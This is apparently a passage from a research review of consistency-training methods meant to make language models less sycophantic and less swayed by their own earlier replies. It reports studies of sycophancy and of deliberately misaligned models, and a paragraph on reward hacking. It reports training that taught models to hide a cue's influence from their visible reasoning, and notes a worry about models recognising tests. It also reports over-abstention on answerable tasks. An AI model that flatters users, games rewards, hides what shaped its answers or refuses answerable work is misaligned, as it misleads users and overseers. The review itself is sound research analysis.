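During training, the program picked the hinted option at random, so the hint was sometimes right and always avoiding it would not have worked. In the tests, which used other question sets, the hints always pointed to a wrong option. The untrained model chose that option 35.5% of the time and the trained one 15.6%. Without any hint, the model chose it 12.5% of the time, so the hint's effect fell from 23 percentage points to 3. The trained model was right on 59.0% of hinted questions and 59.4% of clean ones,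 compared with 48.0% and 61.7% before training. Training may have slightly reduced accuracy on clean questions, but it almost eliminated the gap between the two.

There is some evidence that the model also learned to ignore things it should have followed. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on unusual tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes.

### Challenges, earlier answers and rewordings

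The training examples contained only hints inside a single prompt. Chua and colleagues also tested other cues, two of which come from earlier turns and so are more relevant to conversations. In one test, the model answered a question correctly and the user asked "Are you sure?". In the other, the researchers put a wrong answer into the history as the model's own and asked the model to explain its reasoning without being biased by that answer.

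The control in the table is GPT-3.5 Turbo after the same amount of training on its own responses to prompts without misleading cues. It shows how much of the change comes from further training alone.

| Behaviour | Untrained | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the wrong option the user suggests | 35.5% | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Changes a right answer after "Are you sure?" | 49.5% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
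| Repeats a planted wrong answer | 45.7% | 44.0% | 37.0% |

Training against hints made the model much less likely to change its answer when a challenge didn't suggest another one. But the researchers challenged only right answers, so the model may just have learned to keep its answer whether or not it is right. The first answers in this test contained no reasoning. With reasoning included, the untrained model changed its answer far less often, because it copied its earlier argument.

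After training, the effect of showing the model a planted wrong answer as its own earlier answer fell only from 33 points to about 25. These figures subtract the 12.5% of the time the model chooses that option anyway. Learning to discount what a user says seems to do little to reduce the influence of the model's own earlier answers, which fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that a visible answer influences the model because it appears as the model's own.

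A passage arguing for a wrong option also kept most of its effect, which fell from 67 to 59 points, even though the user said they didn't know whether the argument was correct. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas most of the other cues just point to an option.

Training the model to ignore users' opinions didn't make its answers more stable when only the wording of the question changed. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each question, and the researchers measured the entropy of the ten answers, which is 0 bits if all agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards. It was also 1.10 in the control, so the small increase probably comes from further training in general. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower value was possible.

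Some misleading cues can't be removed from the prompt, so there is no cue-free answer for the model to match. The order of two texts being compared is one example, because they must appear in some order. GPT-3.5 often changed its verdict when the order was reversed, and the training didn't help with that.

### Matching internal states instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked whether training could act on a model's internal states before it writes anything. To check that this could work, they first overwrote Gemma 2 2B's internal states as it read a hinted question, replacing them with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the edit. Overwriting a single layer achieved only 65%, so the hint's influence apparently isn't confined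 to one layer.

Activation consistency training changes the weights so that the network produces these states by itself. Write *h* for the internal state at one layer and one token in the model being trained, and *h*₀ for the corresponding state in a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

average over layers and tokens of ‖*h*(hinted prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖².

If a state consisted of two numbers, say (1, 3) with the hint and (2, 1) without it, this squared distance would be 1 + 4 = 5. Training lowers the average distance. The frozen copy keeps the target fixed, so the clean states can't drift towards the hinted ones.

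Each token compared needs a counterpart in the other prompt, and training on all positions was unstable, so the researchers compared only the text that both prompts share at the end. This text includes the whole question if the hint comes first, but little more than the markers that close the user's message if the hint comes last. A challenge such as "Are you sure?" always comes last, so the method would have few tokens to compare.

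Irpan and colleagues compared this method with bias-augmented training on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each model avoided a user's wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: untrained | Bias-augmented | Activation | MMLU: untrained | Bias-augmented | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
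| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Bias-augmented training improved Gemini, the only commercial model in the test, by 3.2 points, while activation training barely improved it and lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points. Gemini scored much better before training, so it had less room to improve.

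Matching internal states was not too difficult, but it also did not work much better than matching words, although the researchers had expected one or the other. The two methods seem to change the network differently. In Gemma 3 4B, bias-augmented training moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, even as the responses became more alike.

The target should come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on clean responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it adopted wrong suggestions more often. They also tried preference optimisation, with the clean response as the better reply and the hinted response as the worse one. This was the best method for the smallest Gemma model, but it reduced Gemini's rate of avoiding the suggestion from 86.0% to 73.0%.

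### Training on what the model writes after the hint

Bias-augmented training uses a fixed set of responses that the model wrote without a hint. In real use, the model reads the hint and may begin its reasoning with a sentence about what the user wants. The training examples never begin this way, so the model can't learn from them how to continue after such a sentence. Han and colleagues argue that models trained this way tend to memorise the surface features of the examples.

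Their on-policy consistency training lets the model write its own response to the hinted prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt, followed by that same response, and assigns a probability to each token. Write *y*ₜ for a token of the response, π for the model in training and π₀ for the frozen copy. The training signal for the token is

δₜ = ln π(*y*ₜ | hinted prompt, earlier tokens) − ln π₀(*y*ₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

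Suppose the model is about to name an option in the lung cancer question. It gives A a probability of 0.6 with the hint, and the frozen copy gives A 0.1 without it. If the model writes A, then δ = ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.79. A positive δ means the hint has made the token more likely, so training makes it less likely. If the model instead writes C, which has a probability of 0.3 with the hint and 0.8 without it, then δ = ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ −0.98, and training makes C more likely.

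Weighting these values by how often the model writes each option gives 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.78, if each remaining option has the same probability in both cases. This is the KL divergence of the hinted distribution from the clean one. When it is zero, the model meets the condition for history independence on this prompt.

Han and colleagues trained three open reasoning models on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 2,000 other MMLU questions with differently worded hints. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that the user had suggested. "Supervised" is their version of bias-augmented training.

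| Model | Untrained | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

These rates include mistakes that the models also make without a hint. After subtracting those mistakes, the hint's average effect is 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after supervised training and 2.4 after the on-policy method. The on-policy method therefore removed about three quarters of the hint's influence, a larger reduction than the unadjusted rates show.

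On the lung cancer question, Qwen3-8B still chose A after supervised training, although it again identified C as the answer the evidence supports. After on-policy training, it answered C.

About one answer in nine still differed between the clean and hinted prompts. The net shift towards the hinted answer was only 2.4 points, so most of these changes must have gone to other options or cancelled out. A model can therefore show little sycophancy on average and still change some of its answers when a hint is added.

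The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. Han and colleagues tested performance on difficult science questions, mathematics and instruction following. Supervised training lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. Part of the drop from supervised training may depend on details of the training data. In an earlier run, some examples lacked the model's reasoning section, which taught the model to skip reasoning altogether, and the researchers had to remove those examples.

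The on-policy method is slower because the model has to write new responses throughout training. Three runs took about 48 hours and cost roughly $50 in computing fees, while six supervised runs took 2.5 hours and cost $9. The researchers didn't compare either method with ordinary preference optimisation or with reinforcement learning on right answers.

Unlike Chua and colleagues, they used only hints that pointed to a wrong option, in both training and testing, so the models may have partly learned to avoid the user's suggestion.

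### When the clean answer is wrong

If a model wrongly believes that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan, consistency training teaches it to keep giving that answer even when the user says "I think it's Astana". Similarly, in one of the training examples that Han and colleagues print, the hint names a wrong option and the frozen copy of the model chooses the same option without seeing the hint, so the wrong answer becomes the training target.

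Wrong targets are common. On the question sets that Chua and colleagues used for training, GPT-3.5's answers without misleading cues were right between 59% and 91% of the time. The training still worked because it aims to make the model answer the same way with and without the cue, and wrong targets do that as well as right ones. It can raise accuracy on questions with misleading cues to the level the model reaches without them, but no higher. If the model later learns more, its old answers become outdated and the developer has to generate new targets.

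One partial remedy is to give the frozen copy more information than the model in training. Han and colleagues did this with safety facts. For example, the frozen copy was given the fact that children under 24 months shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training was given only a parent's request for a snack recipe. The trained model then mentioned such dangers more often without a reminder, including in subject areas that its training didn't cover. If a model has learned a country's capital badly, the extra information could be an encyclopedia entry. But the researchers chose safety facts because models usually know them already and fail to mention them, and they say that their method doesn't introduce new knowledge.

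Whoever builds the pairs also decides what counts as evidence. If the hinted prompt contains an encyclopedia entry and the clean prompt doesn't, the model learns to ignore encyclopedia entries. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might generalise from irrelevant information and start to ignore relevant details, but their tests for this were limited. None of the three experiments on users' hints measured whether the trained model still accepts a correction backed by good evidence. This is the most important gap, because Ma and colleagues found that less yielding often meant fewer justified corrections.

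### Training that made sycophancy worse

If the clean responses contain bad behaviour, consistency training may spread it. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using open models that they had first trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they used examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models then also confirmed wrong proposals, such as 8 for 48 and 18, when the answer is 6.

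Activation consistency training raised these models' sycophancy rate by a further 18.8 percentage points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs lowered it. Bias-augmented training raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, a split that could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with earlier results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used normally trained models, whose responses to clean prompts (those without misleading cues) are mostly not sycophantic, so training a model to match them helps. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic throughout, and even their responses to clean prompts often showed the problem. This explanation is plausible, but it is less clear how it applies when the clean prompt contains nothing to agree with, as in their example pair, where the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and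 21.

They also tested five methods that encourage a model to agree with itself without using a clean prompt, for example by training it on the most confident of three responses, on responses that stay the same across formats, or on revised versions of its own drafts. Training on revised drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. As a control, they trained models on one response to each prompt, with no selection or revision, and sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points). So the selection or revision step seems to matter, since training on a model's own text isn't harmful in itself.

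The same training often reduced other kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell by 55.2 points with activation training and 48.5 with bias-augmented training. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does consistently. Their sycophantic models followed one template of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many different forms and decreased when models were trained for consistency.

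Sycophancy increased mainly in base models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 versions, the average change was +19.8 points for the base models and −0.2 for the instruction-tuned ones. Consistency training is therefore less worrying when applied to a finished chat assistant than when applied early in development. These results support reducing sycophancy in the clean responses before consistency training and measuring it again afterward.

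### Following a hint without mentioning it

When a prompt contains no misleading hint, the model's response never mentions one. Training a model to copy these responses therefore teaches it not to mention the hint as well as not to follow it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that models can learn not to mention the hint better than they learn not to follow it.

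They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B with prompts that contained an argument for a wrong option, then tested them with six kinds of cue on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Among the responses where the cue had switched the answer to the one it favored, they measured the share that mentioned the cue. Bias-augmented training substantially reduced this share in both models, both for the cue used in training and, on average, for the others. Training on clean prompts alone didn't have this effect. So when a cue changes the answer after bias-augmented training, a user who reads the model's reasoning is less likely to notice.

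Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model chooses the suggested option. The model answers the hinted prompt many times, 128 in the experiment, and the clean prompt equally often. Write *p* for the share of hinted responses that choose the suggested option and *q* for the share of clean responses that do. Each hinted response earns

reward = −(*p* − *q*)(*T* − *p*),

where *T* is 1 if the response chooses the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't.

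Suppose the model chooses the suggested option in 40% of responses with the hint and 5% of responses without it, a difference of 0.35. A response that follows the hint earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14, so reinforcement learning makes the model follow the hint less often. Once the two rates are equal, every response earns zero. If the model chooses the suggested option less often with the hint than without it, the signs reverse and training pushes the rate back up. The reward therefore doesn't favour contradicting the user, and it doesn't restrict the rest of the response, which can still mention the user's suggestion.

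Rate matching reduced the influence of the training cue less than bias-augmented training did. Averaged over the other cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama. On GPT-OSS, rate matching reduced the average influence of those cues, while bias-augmented training made no significant difference. After rate matching, the models mentioned the cues about as often as before or more often, except that GPT-OSS mentioned the training cue less often.

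Bias-augmented training failed on GPT-OSS mainly because of the planted earlier answer, the only cue in the test that involved more than one turn. The model switched to that answer more often after the training than before. In Chua and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, the influence of a planted answer fell slightly after the training. These results give little reason to expect that training against users' hints will make a model less influenced by its own earlier answers. Developers who want that effect probably need to include earlier replies in the training pairs, which means matching answers across whole conversation histories.

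The rate-matching experiment has several limitations. Imran and colleagues compared single responses in the test, so some switches towards the cue happened by chance, and a response has no reason to mention a cue that didn't affect it. They also counted very indirect references to the cue as mentions. Rate matching needs far more computation per question, but it worked with 64 training questions, whereas bias-augmented training needed at least 2,000.

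They didn't test on-policy consistency training, but it should create similar pressure. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the model writes that the user is confident in D and probably wants that answer. The frozen copy's prompt contains no user opinion, so it must assign that sentence a very low probability, and training will discourage it. Training doesn't remove every such mention. In another example, after on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b writes that the user wants a defence of D and that D is wrong, then chooses the right option.

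### Should answers to related questions agree?

Pres and colleagues propose training models on groups of responses, and they see training against hints as one case of this more general approach. They propose this because developers normally judge each response separately, and a response in which the model gives in to the user can look reasonable until it is compared with the same model's response to someone else.

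In their formulation, a function φ takes two questions and the model's two answers. It returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and training raises its average value. When a question is asked with and without a user's opinion, the answers are consistent if they are the same. When two statements contradict each other, the answers are consistent if the model accepts at most one of the statements.

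Suppose a model answers yes to "Is Astana the capital of Kazakhstan?" 90% of the time and to "Is Almaty the capital of Kazakhstan?" 30% of the time, in separate conversations. It accepts both in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, so the average of φ is −0.27. Training could raise the average to zero by making the model always reject Almaty, but also by making it always reject Astana or always reject both.

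Pres and colleagues recognise this danger. A model might also learn to give answers so cautious that they never contradict anything. Pres and colleagues recommend adding agreement to the usual training objectives, so that the model still has to be helpful and specific. Someone must now specify which answers should agree, but they argue that recognising a contradiction is easier than writing the right answer, and that existing models can do much of this work. They leave open how often requiring agreement would make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context. They also discuss a more speculative worry, that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could give a model a stable picture of itself and help it recognise when it is being tested.

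Contradictions between models' simple answers were common in 2025. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models to compare pairs of historical events or people by date and pairs of US places by position. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit all three answers. The researchers arranged the items in an order that fitted most of the answers, then divided the number of answers that conflicted with that order by the number of pairs.

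For a set of items from ancient history, this score was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 83.7% for DeepSeek-V2-16B. The very high scores probably don't reflect confused beliefs about history, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders, and a model that always replied "before" would score 100%. Many errors in the east–west comparisons also came from mishandling negative longitudes.

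The researchers could repair a set of answers by reversing those that conflicted with the order, but the result was only as good as the majority of the answers. They point out that a model could place every country at the North Pole and give each an area of one square metre, and its answers would be consistent but useless.

### When agreement and independence conflict

Within a conversation, agreement between answers can conflict with history independence. Suppose the imagined model, which answers Astana nine times in ten, happens to say that the capital is Almaty. The user then asks whether the capital is in the north, where Astana is, or in the south, where Almaty is. The model has to say south to agree with its earlier answer, but history independence requires it to answer as it would in a new conversation, where it would usually say north.

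If the model always keeps to its first answer, both answers are right in 90% of conversations and both are wrong in 10%. If it answers each question independently, both are right in 81%, both are wrong in 1%, and they contradict each other in 18%. The second answer is right 90% of the time either way, but the user is warned that something is wrong only when the answers contradict each other.

Training for agreement within conversations would therefore reward the model for letting its earlier answers influence later ones, which history independence is meant to prevent. Pres and colleagues' objective avoids this if the model answers each question in a separate conversation, as in the example with the two yes/no questions. Training then has to make the clean answers agree. Once the model answers "Astana" and "north" almost every time, it can ignore its earlier replies and still rarely contradict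 them.

When a contradiction does occur, the model can still resolve it openly. It could answer north, identify the conflict with its earlier answer about Almaty, and correct that answer or look the fact up. To do this, it has to check its earlier answer rather than treat it as evidence.

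## Can a model be trained to answer as if its earlier replies were not there?

Models can largely be trained to do this, at least when they are small and the tasks have checkable answers. The most direct method trains a model to finish a gradually revealed task as it would if the user had given all the information at once. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on maths problems when the information came gradually. It also left the model almost unaffected by a wrong solution inserted as if the model had written it. However, deleting the earlier replies worked nearly as well, and the experiments cover neither open factual conversations nor the strongest current models. Another approach trains the model to wait until it has enough information, and combining the two looks promising.

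### Two copies score the same answer

When a user reveals a task piece by piece, the clean prompt is the complete task in one message. Once it has all the pieces, the model should ignore its earlier guesses.

Lin and colleagues, who proposed canonical-context consistency, call their method Canonical-Context On-Policy Distillation. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities, and here both models start as the same network. A frozen copy receives the complete task. The copy in training receives the conversation that reveals the task gradually, including its own premature replies, and generates a final answer. Both copies compute next-token probabilities at each point in that answer, as in the on-policy training against users' hints.

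Write *h* for the gradual conversation, *c* for the complete task, and *y*₁ … *y*_T for the tokens of the final answer. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the frozen copy, the loss is

(1/*T*) Σₜ D(π(· | *h*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | *c*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)),

the KL divergence averaged over the answer's tokens. The frozen copy never writes an answer of its own, and the right answer doesn't appear in the formula.

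The loss covers only the final answer because the two copies don't have the same evidence until the user's last message. Before then, the frozen copy has read facts that the user hasn't yet mentioned. Training the model to match it on earlier replies would teach the model to guess those facts, and would penalise sensible replies such as a request for more details.

In theory, a small enough loss guarantees similar answers. If the per-token divergences sum to at most ε over the whole answer, the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, differs by at most √(ε/2) between the two copies. For ε = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. But keeping a 100-token answer within that ε requires an average divergence of only 0.0002 per token, so the method has to be judged by its test results.

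### One training step

Suppose a user asks, "How many apples does Nadia have left?" and then adds that she picked 6 baskets of 10 apples. The model replies that she has 60. The user then writes that she sold 4 baskets. The right answer is 20, but because the model has already answered 60, it may subtract 4 apples instead of 4 baskets and get 56.

The copy in training reads this conversation and writes, "Nadia has 56 apples left." The frozen copy reads the whole problem in one message, followed by the same answer one token at a time. Say that after "Nadia has", the two copies give these probabilities:

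| Next token | Copy in training | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 70% | 5% |
| 20 | 30% | 95% |

The divergence at this point is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.95) = 1.50. Both copies give "apples" a high probability after "Nadia has 56", so the other tokens add almost nothing to the total. If the answer has six tokens, the average loss per token is 1.50/6 = 0.25. Training then shifts probability from 56 to 20 for this conversation.

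The loss compares all the probabilities rather than only the chosen token, so it would be the same at this point if the model had happened to write 20. The model can therefore also learn when it gets the right answer by luck.

### Results on six kinds of task

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 conversations about school maths problems. They trained a small set of added weights, about 0.5% of the model's size. In the tests, the user revealed the pieces in a fixed order and only the last answer counted. The scores, out of 100, were as follows:

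| Task | Complete prompt: before | After | Gradual: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 90.2 | 90.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Code | 70.4 | 75.5 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Calling software tools | 97.0 | 98.0 | 58.0 | 83.7 |
| Database queries | 88.0 | 85.1 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
| Describing tables | 38.3 | 37.4 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 14.4 |

The model trained only on maths, so its gains on the other five tasks suggest that it learned something about conversations in general. The gain on summaries is small enough to be chance. The maths test had just 103 problems, each repeated ten times, and the 95% confidence interval for the 16.6-point gain on it runs from 6.8 to 26.2 points.

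Training on factual questions also carried over to maths. After training on 1,000 conversations based on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, the model scored 76.7% on gradual maths. This is the closest the experiment came to factual questions, but the test was still arithmetic.

Other models gained less on maths. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.5% to 53.5%, and Qwen3-4B only from 55.2% to 56.9%. The training helped Qwen3-4B more on the other five tasks, where its average rose from 29.1 to 45.0.

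### A wrong solution in the model's own voice

A more direct test of how models' own answers influence them began with a complete maths problem and a planted reply, in which the model appeared to say that it had solved the problem and checked its calculation. The answer in that reply was wrong, usually by one. The user then asked for the final answer.

When a wrong number was planted in the model's own earlier reply, the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model scored 89.3%. When the wrong number came from the user as a "verified" hint, the untrained model scored 63.1% and the trained one 88.3%. The two planted messages differed in wording and position, so the results don't establish whether the untrained model gave more weight to its own replies than to the user's messages.

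By contrast, training GPT-3.5 Turbo against users' hints only slightly reduced the influence of a planted earlier answer. Putting the model's own replies into the training conversations may explain the better result here, though the models and tests also differ. But the planted number was always wrong, so a model that ignored every earlier answer would do just as well. The model could also work out the answer again from the prompt, as in the running-sum experiment.

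Lin and colleagues also looked at where the untrained model's errors came from. In 324 of 537 gradual conversations, the model gave its own earlier wrong answer at least as much probability as the right one. Masking the words that stated the wrong answer shifted the model towards the right answer in these cases and had almost no effect in the other 213.

### Do prompts or deletion work as well?

Ordinary training on maths conversations was less effective. Supervised fine-tuning left gradual maths accuracy at 65.9%, although it helped on other tasks. Reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers raised it to 74.8% but slightly lowered the average on the other tasks. Replacing the frozen copy with the larger Qwen3-14B gave only 69.9%, even though that model is better at maths. This fits the idea that Qwen3-8B already had the necessary ability and needed to learn to use it in conversation.

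Lin and colleagues also tried two prompts. "Reset-then-answer" tells the model to summarise the current goal in one sentence before every reply. "Defer-until-complete" tells it to check before every reply whether it has all the information it needs, and to wait if it doesn't. The table shows accuracy on gradual maths.

| Change at answering time | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 82.5% |
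| Defer-until-complete | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| Reset-then-answer | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Second copy of Qwen3-8B rewrites the request | 79.6% | – |
| Neutral text replaces earlier replies | 80.6% | – |

Both prompts made the trained model worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that a mistaken summary or check becomes one more earlier reply that can mislead the model.

The last row shows that replacing the earlier replies with phrases such as "Message received" helped the untrained model almost as much as the training did. The difference of 1.9 points is about two of the 103 problems. So on this test, the trained model behaved much as if its earlier replies weren't there.

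The advantage of training is that useful replies can stay in the conversation. To check whether the trained model still used them, Lin and colleagues had it make up a number, remember it, and add it to the final answer. It scored 82.5%, the same as without the extra step. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the user told the model to remember the number, and an old calculation or a passage from a search tool comes with no such instruction.

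The gain for stronger models is uncertain. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replacing the earlier replies of five newer models raised their scores by only 2.7 points on average. Earlier replies seem to harm small models' performance much more. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted all earlier replies before Qwen2.5-7B gave its final answer. Its maths score rose from 60.2% to 78.0%, and its score for calling software tools rose from 16.8% to 54.5%. Still, training towards the complete prompt could also reduce errors caused by the user's scattered messages, which remain when the replies are deleted.

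### Rewarding a model for waiting

Lin and colleagues' method does not train the premature replies themselves, so someone asking about Nadia's apples might still read "60" before the model says 20. A model that waited for the missing information would keep that error from the user and out of the conversation history.

Rewarding only right answers discourages a model from waiting for more information, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't have enough information" never does. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore also rewards abstention, or declining to answer. If a training conversation contains every piece of the task, a right final answer earns 1. If it stops before the last piece, abstaining earns 1 and any other reply earns 0. In a conversation that stopped after Nadia's baskets, the model would earn 1 for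 abstaining and 0 for answering 60.

Early in training, the model rarely reaches a right answer in long conversations, so it would get little feedback from them. The researchers therefore use a curriculum, in which tasks get steadily harder. The model first solves complete problems, and its usual reward on these becomes the baseline. It then gets tasks split into two pieces, and the number of pieces increases each time its average reward reaches 80% of the baseline. After mastering five pieces, it practises on conversations of random length.

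Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems given piece by piece rose from 72.8% to 82.2%. When information was still missing, the model identified the task as unanswerable in 73.4% of cases, up from 33.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on replies from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this rate to only 49.0%.

The balance between the two rewards matters a lot. The table shows how Qwen3-1.7B's results changed as the share of training conversations with missing information grew. The second column gives accuracy on gradual tasks as a percentage of accuracy when all the pieces are in one message.

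| Conversations with missing information | Relative accuracy | Abstains when it should |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so if too many of the training conversations are incomplete, the model starts to abstain even when it has all the information it needs. Models trained only to resist persuasion similarly overdid the behaviour they were rewarded for.

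### Training the earlier replies too

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) combine two kinds of training. They first fine-tune a model to ask for missing details, then train its final answers to match those it gives when it receives the complete task at once. On maths problems revealed over several messages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.7% before training, 55.6% after the first stage and 71.7% after both. This closed the gap with its original score of 71.5% on problems given in one message.

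Lin and colleagues had raised the same model only to 53.5%. The scoring rules differed because the simulated user in *Found in Conversation* stops as soon as an answer is right. But the gap between the scores is large enough to suggest that preventing premature answers brings some additional improvement.

The second stage worked much better when the model read its own requests for details than when the program inserted ready-made ones (71.7% versus 60.0%). The method also raised the score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 61.2% to 82.4%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, lost 7.6 points when it got all the pieces at once.

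For each earlier reply, MAIGO trains the model to match the probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself. The copy is given only the user's messages so far, without the model's own replies. Neither the model nor the copy gets the later messages, so the copy's probabilities can't reflect facts in them that are hidden from the model. For the final answer, the copy also gets the complete task.

Qwen2.5-7B's average score across four kinds of task rose from 52.8 to 66.1, compared with 55.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the training on earlier replies, it reached 61.6. These scores are averages of four training runs, which is important for differences this small. In *SMOPD*, Jiang and Huang (2026) used a variant of this method to train a smaller model twice with identical settings, and the two results differed by 2.5 points.

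A model can also learn to write notes that replace the conversation history. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep compact notes and update them regularly. It did better than models trained on full histories, even when it received the full history itself. But a mistake in the notes would presumably persist, just like a mistake in an earlier reply.

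### When the user corrects an earlier statement

A model can't always wait for the correct information before answering. If the user gives a complete problem with a wrong number and corrects it later, answering the first version is reasonable. The model then has to replace an answer that was right for the old number.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, include such corrections in their tests. They use reinforcement learning and train only on conversations where the model does worse than with the complete, corrected task. The reward for a final reply is

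(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1/*G*) × *s*,

where *G* is the number of replies the model writes for each conversation. The term *s* measures how likely the reply would be if the original model had read the complete task. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. With eight replies, this bonus is at most 1/8, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one. Using the bonus alone worked about as well as the full reward, which would be useful where nobody can check the answers automatically.

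Training with the bonus raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on maths problems with corrections from 66.9% to 82.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well (83.6%), so the bonus wasn't necessary here. The bonus helped more when the user only added information (85.7%, against 80.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning). Preference optimisation lowered accuracy after corrections to 52.2%. These results are a rare sign that a model can learn to depend less on its earlier replies and still accept new facts. But all the corrections were valid, so the test doesn't show whether the model would also accept a false one.

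An earlier reply can also become part of the task. For example, if the model proposes a plan and the user agrees, the model should follow it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) trains on pairs of conversations that are identical until the user either keeps the proposal or revises it. The frozen copy of the model gets a single prompt that states the resulting task. A model that always ignores its earlier proposals, or always keeps them, would fail in one of the two conversations.

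Even a model that correctly tracks a change may not act on it. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to list which formatting instructions were in force and which the user had withdrawn. On familiar kinds of instruction, the list was exactly right in 92% of turns. Yet in the main test, which included unfamiliar kinds, the model followed withdrawn instructions 24.6% of the time, up from 13.0% before training. The rate fell to 9.4% after they applied preference optimisation to pairs of replies in which the worse one followed a withdrawn instruction. The earlier supervised training had used only good replies, so it did not directly discourage the old behaviour.

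Two more methods use mistakes in training. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) starts from a partly wrong solution and trains only on the corrected continuation, so the model doesn't learn to produce the error. *PivotOPD* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. It trains them both to avoid a decisive mistake and to recover after making one.

### From tasks to factual conversations

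Applying the method of Lin and colleagues to factual answers would require different training pairs. In the second Kazakhstan conversation, for example, the model has answered Almaty and the user asks "Are you sure?". The frozen copy would be given only the question about the capital. Training would then raise the probability of Astana.

Abstention would help less, because the question is complete from the start. Teaching the model to say that it isn't sure of the capital might still be useful, but the model would have to judge its own knowledge rather than notice that information is missing. Li, Chen and colleagues trained only on maths and code, and leave factual questions to future work.

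As in training against users' hints, the frozen copy's prompt would have to include any evidence the user supplied, and the model would inherit the frozen copy's mistakes. In the maths experiment, Qwen3-8B still got about one in ten complete problems wrong after training.
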